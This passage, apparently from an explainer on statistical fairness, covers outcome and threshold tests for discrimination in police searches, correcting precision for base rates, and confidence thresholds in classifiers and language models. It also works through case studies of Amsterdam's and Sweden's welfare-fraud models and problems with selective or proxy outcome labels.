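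The argument holds for the last borrower the bank accepts, or the least suspicious driver the police search, but the available data cover all borrowers and all searches. The legal scholar Ian Ayres set out this objection in detail in 2002. The earlier example of armed pedestrians, in which one search standard produced different success rates, illustrates it.

Several economists tried to make the test work. In 2001, Knowles and colleagues proposed a model in which drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and officers weigh finds against effort. In equilibrium, every driver is equally likely to be carrying something, so average and marginal success rates are the same. Engel and Tillyer objected that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Anwar and Fang compared how officers of different races rank the groups they search,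 but this method cannot detect a bias that all officers share. Arnold and colleagues directly estimated outcomes for people at the margin. Their method works only where cases reach decision makers more or less at random and there are records of what each decision maker did.

### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel tried to infer the threshold from ordinary police records in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016). Their threshold test assumes that an officer who stops a driver accurately estimates the probability that the driver has contraband, and searches if that estimate exceeds a threshold, which may depend on the driver's race and the police department. The test also assumes that the estimates for each race in each department follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The search rate is the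 share of estimates above the threshold, and the success rate, the share of searches that find contraband, is the average of those estimates.

Many combinations of curve and threshold produce the same search rate and hit rate. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of these searches. Both the benchmark test and the outcome test indicate bias against the group searched more. The figures are consistent with thresholds of 30% for that group and 35% for the other, which would confirm the bias. But they are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% and 25%, which would mean the bias is against the other group. In the second case, officers can more easily tell guilty from innocent drivers in the group they search less, so its risk estimates are more spread out.

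Each race in each department has three unknowns (two for the curve and one for the threshold) but only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that each of the two numbers describing a curve combines a race effect and a department effect. With 4 groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with little data towards the average.

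They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

| Driver | Share of stops with a search | Searches that found contraband | Inferred search threshold | 95% interval for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
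| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

Average precision was a poor guide to marginal precision. Searches of Black drivers succeeded almost as often as searches of white drivers, but the inferred threshold for Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. Searches of Asian drivers succeeded six points less often than searches of white drivers, which would indicate discrimination under the outcome test, but the inferred thresholds for the two groups were about the same.

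In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results. Police there searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white ones, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. By the outcome test, the officers were biased against white drivers. The threshold test gave a lower threshold for Black drivers, 6% against 9%, because the inferred curve for Black drivers had four times as much of its mass above 20%. Simoiu and colleagues think this difference is plausible because stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search after an officer saw suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time. They also argue that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops, but this is a weaker reason because it relies on the kind of conclusion the test is supposed to check.

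The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost exactly and the success rates to within about 3 points. However, opposite patterns of bias can fit the same rates, and the model's assumed structure determines which pattern it infers. The results held up when Simoiu and colleagues generated artificial data in which the threshold varied randomly from stop to stop, but systematic variation would be more of a problem. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night, the model would infer a lower threshold for Black drivers even if race played no part in the decision to search.

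### Combining two imperfect tests

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, by Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel, presents a later method that needs much less structure. It combines the benchmark and outcome tests and reports bias only when they agree. For police searches, they agree when officers search one group more often and find contraband on its members less often. Goel also worked on the threshold test, which the paper describes as sensitive to the exact form of the model and not fully determined by the data.

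Gaebler and Goel prove that the combined test is right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk either rises steadily or falls steadily as risk increases. This is another monotone likelihood ratio, but it compares the two groups rather than people with and without the condition. It implies that one group has the higher base rate, is at least as likely as the other to be above any threshold, and has at least as high an average risk among its members above that threshold.

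The short proof in the preprint starts by assuming that officers do not apply a lower search threshold to group X than to group Y.

- If X has the lower base rate, fewer of its members are above Y's threshold, and a higher threshold for X can only reduce that number. Officers therefore search X no more often than Y.
- If X has the higher base rate, its members above Y's threshold are at least as risky on average as those of Y, and a higher threshold for X can only raise that average. Searches of X therefore succeed at least as often.

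In either case, if officers search X more often than Y but their searches of X succeed less often, they must be using a lower threshold for X.

The condition fails for groups E and G in the earlier example. If the score is the chance that an applicant repays a loan, and the bank lends at 0.5 or above, it lends to 50 people in E and only 5 in G, and those in G repay more often, 84% against 78%. The combined test would find discrimination against G, although the threshold is the same for both groups. The ratio of people in G to people in E is 1.9 at a score of 0.1, 0.05 at 0.6 and 0.13 at 0.9, so it falls and then rises. Gaebler and Goel give a similar case with smooth curves, in which one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's.

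The researchers estimated risk distributions from real data on online loans, reoffending, contraband on pedestrians and passing the American bar exam, and the condition held approximately in all four. In the earlier simulations, where the outcome test alone often went wrong, the combined test nearly always identified the right direction when it gave an answer. These checks use only the information in the data sets, not everything the decision makers saw. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, proposes an index of how badly the condition would have to fail before a verdict could change. The index compares the spread of reviewers' scores between groups. For authors at more and less prestigious institutions, the ratio of the variances was 1.01, and the index put the breaking point at 15.1. The index is a rule of thumb that does not follow from the theorem, but it at least makes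 the assumption explicit.

Gaebler and Goel then applied the test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 police agencies in California. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have found bias against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. The California records are too incomplete to estimate each person's risk, so nobody can check the condition there directly. The argument that it holds relies on the similar data about pedestrians.

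An inconclusive result is weak evidence of equal treatment, especially when base rates are far apart. Suppose that police search people in A and B who score at least 2 on the raw score of the normal model. That score corresponds to a risk of 42% in B and 74% in A. Gaebler and Goel would call this a double standard, because they judge a threshold by the true risk and not by the score. But the police search people in B half as often as people in A, so the test is inconclusive. If the threshold in A stayed the same, the test would not detect the bias until police were searching people in B whose risk was below about 26%.

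## Why expected accuracy differs from realised accuracy

An operator's expected precision usually comes from a test done before the system goes live, which might find that 90% of flags at a given threshold are right. Realised precision is the share of flags that are right in a particular group once the system is in use. It can be far lower than expected, even if the testers made no mistake, because the people they tested differ from the people the operator flags. A simple calculation can sometimes correct the expected figure, but other times correcting it requires new data.

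### One figure for everybody

In the normal model, an operator who wants about three in four flags to be right could test the score on groups A and B together and choose a threshold of 2, where pooled precision is 77%. In use, 85% of the flags in A are right, compared with 60% of those in B. Someone who relies on the pooled figure when acting on flags in B would expect 23 in every 100 to be wrong, but 40 are.

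Pooled precision also depends on how many people come from each group. If B made up only 5% of the people tested, pooled precision would be 85%, and an operator who saw only that figure could not tell that two in five flags in B are wrong. If the operator then moved the system to a district where 90% of people belong to B, pooled precision would fall to 65%, even though precision within each group had stayed the same.

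Reporting precision by group solves this, provided the operator knows each person's group and has enough flagged people in each group to measure its precision.

### Test sets with too many positive cases

Testers often build a test set in which half the people have the condition. If 1 person in 100 has it, they would have to label about 50,000 random people to find 500 cases, whereas a balanced set of 1,000 gives decent estimates of both the true and the false positive rate. Those rates carry over to the field if the people with the condition in the test set resemble those with it in the field, and the same is true of the people without it. Precision does not carry over even then, because it also depends on how common the condition is.

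In a balanced set, the base-rate odds are 1, so the odds that a flag is correct equal the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A precision of 90% on such a set therefore means that this ratio is 9, whatever the distribution of scores. Multiplying the ratio by the base-rate odds in the field gives the odds that a flag is correct there. At a base rate of 10%, the base-rate odds are 1/9, so the odds of a correct flag are 9 × 1/9 = 1, and half of the flags are wrong.

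| Precision on a balanced test set | At a base rate of 30% | At a base rate of 10% | At a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 79% | 50% | 8% |
| 95% | 89% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 50% |

Data from real patients can have the same problem even if nobody balanced it. In the study by Van Calster and colleagues, 49% of the 894 women with ovarian tumours had a malignant one, and 72% of the flags at the 10% threshold were right. In a clinic where one ovarian tumour in ten is malignant, only 23% of the flags would be right if the rule flagged the same shares of malignant and benign tumours.

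An operator who knows each group's base rate can make the correction in seconds. Many operators don't know these rates because they learn the outcome mainly for people they have flagged.

### Probabilities learned at another base rate

A score that estimates a probability seems to avoid this problem, since the operator can read the chance straight off it. But a model learns its probabilities from data with a particular base rate, and they are right only where that base rate holds. The odds of having the condition at a given score are, as before, the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio, so if that ratio is the same in a new population, only the base-rate odds need replacing. Write p for the original probability, π for the base rate in the training data and π′ for the base rate in the new population. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

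p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

and solving for p′ gives

p′ = p × (π′ / π) / [p × (π′ / π) + (1 − p) × (1 − π′) / (1 − π)].

Statisticians also call the base rate the prior, so adjusting a model's probabilities for a new base rate is known as prior correction. Charles Elkan published a form of it in 2001, and Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a version for any number of classes in 2002.

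If a score of 0.9 is calibrated at a base rate of 20%, the person's features must have multiplied the odds by 36, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 1. Where the base rate is 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 36 gives about 1.9 to 1, or a 65% chance. An operator who wants to act there only on a chance of at least 90% would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected score from 0.9 to about 0.977. In the normal model, the same correction turns A's 74% chance at a raw score of 2 into B's 42%.

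Saerens and his co-authors also showed how to estimate an unknown base rate from scores alone. The method starts with probabilities based on the old base rate and averages them over the new population. It takes that average as the new base rate, corrects the probabilities to match, and repeats. Suppose the earlier test, with true and false positive rates of 80% and 10%, was calibrated on the group with a 30% base rate and is then applied to the group with a 10% base rate, where it flags 17% of people. The estimated base rate falls from 30% to 20%, 16%, 14% and 12%, and eventually settles at the correct 10%.

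### When the score behaves differently in a group

This assumes that people with the condition have the same distribution of scores in both populations, and that people without it do too. Suppose the same test is used on another group, where it also flags 17% of people, but the base rate is 5% and the false positive rate is 13.7%. The method of Saerens et al. depends only on how many people the test flags, so it again estimates a base rate of 10%, which implies a precision of 47%. The actual precision is 24%, since only 40 of every 170 flags are right.

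Knowing the true base rate may not help either. Group C from the comparison of causes has the same base rate as A, so prior correction from A to C changes nothing. But a person who scores exactly 2 has only a 48% chance of having the condition in C, compared with 74% in A, because people without the condition score higher in C. An operator can discover this only by collecting outcomes in C.

### Answering only above a confidence threshold

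In selective classification, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, often so that a person can decide. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. The analysis of precision also applies here, with confidence as the score and "the answer is right" as the condition. Selective accuracy is then the precision, and the base rate is the accuracy the model would have if it answered every case.

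Operators raise the threshold because they expect the remaining answers to be more accurate. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text. They grouped examples by the correct answer and by a misleading feature that often goes with it. For example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model that has learned to look for the tube does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, the untreated patients a doctor most needs to find.

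Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more. Accuracy in the worst-performing group fell on a data set about hair colour, rose at some thresholds and fell at others on three more, and rose slowly on a language task. On the language task, as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

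To explain this, Jones and colleagues give every answer a margin, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes all answers with margins between −τ and τ. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

A(τ) = [1 − F(τ)] / [F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)].

They proved a result for margins that are symmetric around their mean and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F is concave below the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. For such margins, raising the threshold always improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and always lowers it otherwise. The table shows this for three groups with normally distributed margins and a standard deviation of 1.

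| Mean margin | Accuracy, all cases answered | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The threshold makes the model more reliable in the strongest and middle groups and less reliable in the weakest. The gap between the strongest and middle groups still grows from 24 to 27 points.

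Jones and colleagues also ask when abstaining would serve the worst group fairly. They compare the results with those of an imaginary classifier that has the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold, spread at random without regard to group. To do at least as well as it would under this classifier, the worst group needs enough borderline answers, meaning answers with a confidence close to zero. If its error rate is four times that of the other groups, it must have at least four times their density of borderline answers. In the table, the middle group's error rate is 2.5 times that of the strongest group, but its density of borderline answers is only 1.6 times as high, so it falls short, as the real models did.

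Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy without abstention became much more equal across groups. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in the worst group on every data set, at roughly the same pace as the yardstick. The technique requires group labels for the training data, which many developers lack.

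### Language models and confidence thresholds

Later work has found similar problems in language models, mostly by comparing languages. Languages are an imperfect stand-in for race or sex, but they have the advantage that researchers can give a model the same item in each one.

In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested "typed decision models", which return a probability for each answer on a fixed list. They fitted thresholds on English examples so that 5% of the answers above the threshold would be wrong. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the realised error rate on new English examples was 2.3% to 5.1%, depending on the model. In German and French it was 7.8% to 12.4%. One model had an average error rate of 22.4% across Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The test items were translations of the same sentences with the same right answers, so base rates were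 identical across languages and prior correction would have had no difference to adjust for.

In another task, sorting voice assistant requests by intent, error rates under the same kind of threshold stayed near 5%, but coverage dropped. One model cleared the threshold on 46.8% of English requests and 10.8% of Swahili requests. An operator who monitored only errors would miss the drop in coverage.

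Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured the loss of coverage. They sent 1,000 such requests in 51 languages to models from three companies and accepted every answer with a probability of at least 0.9. OpenAI's model met the threshold on 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Lower accuracy in other languages explains part of this, so they also compared only requests that a model got right in both English and the other language. The English version still met the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. On the sentence task, the error rate among accepted answers reached 29% in Urdu.

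Separate thresholds did not remove the gap. When Yao and colleagues fitted one for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate in each, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to hold every group to a common error budget, acknowledges that under such a budget a model will always answer less often for a group in which it makes more errors. Machine translation into English worked better, cutting the gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points, but English still led by 7 to 14 points when each language had its own threshold for 5% errors.

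Recalibration may fail because it changes the confidence values attached to answers without changing their order, and the order determines which answers a threshold keeps. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) demonstrates this with multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUC of the models' confidence, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Answering the most confident questions first, a model could answer an average of 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its own English error rate. Recalibrating the confidence separately for each language cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left that share at 7.5%. With perfect ordering, the models could have answered 51%.

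The cause of the worse ordering is less clear. Confidence also ranks answers badly on hard English questions, and when Grimbly compared the African languages only with English questions hard enough to give the same accuracy, the gap nearly vanished. When questions were matched on their difficulty in English, most of the gap remained, but the models still got more of the African-language questions wrong, so the comparison can't show whether weaker confidence estimates or harder questions explain it. Coverage is low for an operator in either case.

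According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which is not specific to language models, a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Several of these problems arose together when Amsterdam tried to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, and the city ran the journalists' tests on its confidential records and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in a joint story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

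In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records and visit homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city meant Smart Check, a predictive model, to replace this first screening so that it would investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it investigated. The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. It flagged every application with a score above 0.56. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy, and according to the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the model could pick out applications worth investigating better than staff.

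The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. If a score of 0.56 was accurate at a base rate of 50%, prior correction turns it into a chance of about 9% at a base rate of 7%. The threshold would have to be 0.94 to keep its original meaning of a 56% chance. The true base rate among applicants is uncertain, partly because the labels depended on caseworkers' judgement, but a gap this large would matter under any plausible figure.

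Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first model. The base rates in the last row follow from the two rows above it. Dividing the share of a group that was wrongly flagged by the group's false positive rate gives the share without the condition.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
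| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Implied base rate in the data | 47% | 60% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were right slightly more often, but non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate were much more likely to be flagged. The city chose to act on the third row, the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. City officials also considered precision, but argued that it measured the model's efficiency, not its impact on vulnerable groups.

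By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The team responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. A model trained on the reweighted data associates non-Western applicants' characteristics less strongly with a need for investigation.

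In tests, the reweighting improved the measure it was supposed to correct, but the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The city then ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in a live pilot in 2023.

| Who was more likely to get a wrong flag | First model | After reweighting, in tests | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Neither | Dutch |
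| Sex | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| Parenthood | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The bias by nationality and sex had reversed. The city was also investigating more people than before, and, according to Lighthouse Reports, a flagged application was hardly more likely to deserve investigation than one a caseworker had picked. However, according to a project page on openresearch.amsterdam, a research site run by the city, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

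Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low for a population with far fewer cases worth investigating, and notes that the city could easily have raised it. The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. In the data behind the first model's figures, 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged equal shares of all Dutch and all non-Dutch applicants in similar data, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Moving to a population with low base rates in both groups would then have left a larger share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged, but the pilot found the opposite. Chance may have contributed in a pilot of this size, but the scores themselves probably behaved differently among the new applicants, which no correction for base rates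 would have fixed.

The project team wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate whom the city had consulted, recommended ending it because he thought the risk of automating unequal treatment was inevitable and nobody had shown that the model was useful enough to justify it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. It could have continued only if the city was certain that the model did not discriminate, and the project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" claim that. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers,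 who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

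## Estimating a precision curve for each group

An operator can measure a threshold's precision in each group only by comparing that group's scores with actual outcomes. The calculation takes minutes, but it is much harder to collect enough outcomes that measure the right thing for the right people. Errors in the outcome data can create an apparent precision gap between two groups or hide a real one.

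### Drawing the curves

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of people whose outcome somebody has verified. As *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out, their data must not have helped to train the model, which usually looks better on cases it has already seen.
2. Split these people by group.
3. In each group, sort the scores from highest to lowest, treat each one as a candidate threshold and calculate precision there.
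4. Calculate an interval around each value, to show how far chance could have moved it.
5. Plot the curves for all groups on the same axes and mark the threshold in use.

Marking the threshold on each group's curve matters because groups with similar curves can still have different error rates at the same threshold. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present *meval*, a software toolbox that compares a medical model's performance between groups and highlights where the threshold falls on each group's curve. They tried it on a model that decides whether a chest X-ray is free of disease. The curves of true against false positive rates were similar for Black and white patients, but a single threshold fell at different points on the two curves, so the groups had different error rates.

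### How many flags are enough

If 12 of 20 flags in a group are right, precision is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If 1,200 of 2,000 are right, precision is again 60%, and the interval runs from about 58% to 62%. These are Wilson intervals, the type that Sutariya and Petersen use for ratios. With n flags, a share q of them right, and z = 1.96, the limits are

[q + z²/2n ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

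The simpler textbook interval, q ± z × √(q(1 − q)/n), is unreliable in small samples. For 7 correct flags out of 8, its upper limit is 110%.

The interval usually widens as the threshold rises, because fewer people are above it. Take a sample of 1,000 people from group B of the normal model, rounded to whole people:

| Threshold | Flagged | Right | Precision in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
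| 0 | 543 | 93 | 17% | 14–21% |
| 1 | 212 | 69 | 33% | 27–39% |
| 2 | 51 | 31 | 61% | 47–73% |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 53–98% |

At a threshold of 2, a sample of 1,000 people from A would give an interval of about 78% to 91%, entirely above B's, so the gap would be visible. At a threshold of 3, the same sample would give an interval of 77% to 99%, too wide to detect the true gap of 11 points. Estimating B's precision to within 5 points takes about 370 flags at a threshold of 2, which means scoring about 7,000 people. At a threshold of 3, it takes only about 200 flags, but that means scoring about 25,000 people.

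Neighbouring points on a precision curve are calculated from mostly the same people, so a bump at high thresholds may come from one or two individuals. An operator who picks the threshold where the curve looks best is partly selecting for good luck, and should check the choice on fresh data.

When many groups are compared, some gaps will look large by chance. Sutariya and Petersen shuffle the group labels at random many times and count how often a gap as large as the observed one appears. They then require stronger evidence the more groups they test. The toolbox compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which avoids testing every pair of groups but leaves older women and younger men out of the comparison.

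Estimating precision by group requires a minimum group size. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* drops groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even so, when the same model was trained and tested twice with different random seeds, the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy differed between the two runs 58% of the time. For precision, the minimum should apply to the number of people flagged in each group. Group B needs nearly 500 members to produce 25 flags at a threshold of 2.

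### Outcomes nobody checked

Earlier decisions often determine which people's outcomes are known. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The effect on a precision curve depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag on a benefit claim leads to an investigation, the operator learns the outcomes of flagged people and can draw the curve from the current threshold upwards, but not below it.

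If a flag leads to refusal, the operator never sees the outcomes it needs to calculate precision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released, and a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the available outcomes may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

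Partial checking can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that precision is 60% in two groups, and that investigators check every flag in the first but only the most suspicious half in the second, where 80% of the checked flags turn out to be right. Measured precision then differs by 20 points even though true precision is the same. If true precision in the second group were 45%, and 60% of its checked flags were right, measured precision would be the same in both groups despite a real 15-point gap.

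An analyst can at least put bounds on precision when some flags were never checked. If investigators checked 100 of 200 flags and found 70 right, precision lies between 35% (none of the others right) and 85% (all of them right). *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* builds on this idea, examining every distribution of the missing outcomes that the analyst's assumptions allow. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead trains a model to predict the missing outcomes and measures disparities on the completed data. This gives a single figure, but it can be badly wrong if the unchecked people differ from the checked ones in ways the data do not record.

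Random checks below the threshold are a better remedy. Suppose the operator scores 20,000 people in group B at a threshold of 2, investigates all 1,027 people flagged, and finds that 617 have the condition. The operator also investigates a random 5% of everyone else, including about 160 people who scored between 1 and 2, of whom 38 have the condition. Each person checked represents 20 people, so the operator can estimate that 760 of the 3,200 people in that range have the condition. Precision at a threshold of 1 would then be 1,377 / 4,227, or 33%, the same as in the model. The operator can also use the random checks to estimate the group's base rate and its true and false positive rates.

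Sweden's Social Insurance Agency made such checks on a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 1,047 were picked at random and 5,082 by the agency's model. Precision was only 1.08 times as high for men as for women, but the model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, even though women in the random sample made no more mistakes. Precision was 1.20 times as high for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one, but among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated. According to Computer Weekly, the agency suspended the model after the country's data protection authority intervened.

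Random checks fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong, and they are useful only if investigators judge every case alike. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department gives caseworkers a mix of requests that the model rated low-risk and high-risk. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), caseworkers see no risk rating and do not know that a model made the referral. Requests the model flagged were 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in the random sample.

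### Outcomes that measure something else

Even a complete set of outcomes may not record the condition the operator cares about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data record arrests. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing tends to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans.

Suppose that 60 of 100 flagged people reoffend in each of two groups, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one group and 80% in the other. Precision measured from arrests is then 30% and 48%, so flags appear more reliable in the heavily policed group. If instead 80 flagged people reoffend in the first group and 50 in the second, with the same arrest rates, measured precision is 40% in both, which hides a real gap of 30 points. Collecting more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong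 value. Under-diagnosis causes the same error in medicine, where a correct flag counts as a false alarm if no doctor finds the disease.

Nobody has a record of all crimes, so it is hard to tell how much this affects a particular dataset. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) finds a bias in the COMPAS data similar in size to the bias in arrests that earlier researchers measured by other means. It takes the match as strong evidence, though not proof, that biased arrests are the cause. Adding more data about people can make this problem worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) discusses a simplified case in which arrests depend on both a person's behaviour and the level of policing in the neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, adding it to the model improves predictions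 of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

Precision also depends on how the outcome is defined. To estimate fraud, the Swedish agency drew a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. It counted two or more such days as fraud, without establishing intent. Under that definition, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent, but with a cut-off of four days, just over 6% were. The higher cut-off would lower the base rate of fraud from about 5% of applications to little more than 1%, and the precision of any fraud flag would fall with it.

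### Missing or inferred groups

Estimating a precision curve for each group requires knowing which people belong to which group. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics as a matter of policy. Optional questions about group membership help only partly, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

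The British ministry analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have answered the question about it. Too few of the flagged claimants had done so, so age, taken from the date of birth, was the only legally protected characteristic it could examine. It counted a flag as right if the caseworker refused payment. Flags on claimants aged 55 to 65 were 0.58 times as likely to be right as flags on those aged 35 to 44, and the model referred the older group 2.8 times as often. The ministry, which plans to retrain the model, published only these ratios, so readers can't tell how often a flag is wrong in any age group.

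American analysts often infer people's race when records don't include it. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding does this using how common a person's surname is in each racial group and the racial make-up of the area where they live. A newer version also uses first names. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, applied the newer version to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. It classified 81% of them correctly. Of the voters it labelled Black, 74% were Black, but it identified only 65% of Black voters and labelled most of the remaining Black voters white.

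Such errors mix the groups. Suppose true precision is 60% for Black people and 80% for everyone else, and the flagged people in each inferred group have the same racial mix as the voters in that group. Measured precision would be about 65% for people labelled Black and 78% for those labelled white, so the 20-point gap would shrink to 13 points.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern can instead exaggerate the difference between groups. Xin and colleagues linked the voters to average car insurance premiums in their ZIP codes. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. Mixing the groups would by itself have cut the difference to $1.71, but both the labelling errors and the premiums depended on where people lived. An auditor who has only inferred race cannot tell which effect is stronger.

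*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* tests how missing group labels affect an audit's recommendation. The paper, by Yash Vardhan Tomar, uses American census survey data to choose among several methods of reducing disparities. Hiding some or all of the labels changed the chosen method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%, though each rerun also drew a different sample of people. These results are less reassuring about missing labels than they seem, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and still used them to measure the results. An auditor with no labels would also have the problem of measuring the disparities.

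### Why the area under the curve is a poor comparison

To avoid choosing a threshold, people often summarize performance in one number. A common choice is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against the true positive rate, and the area under it is roughly the average of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at the score of each person who has the condition in turn.

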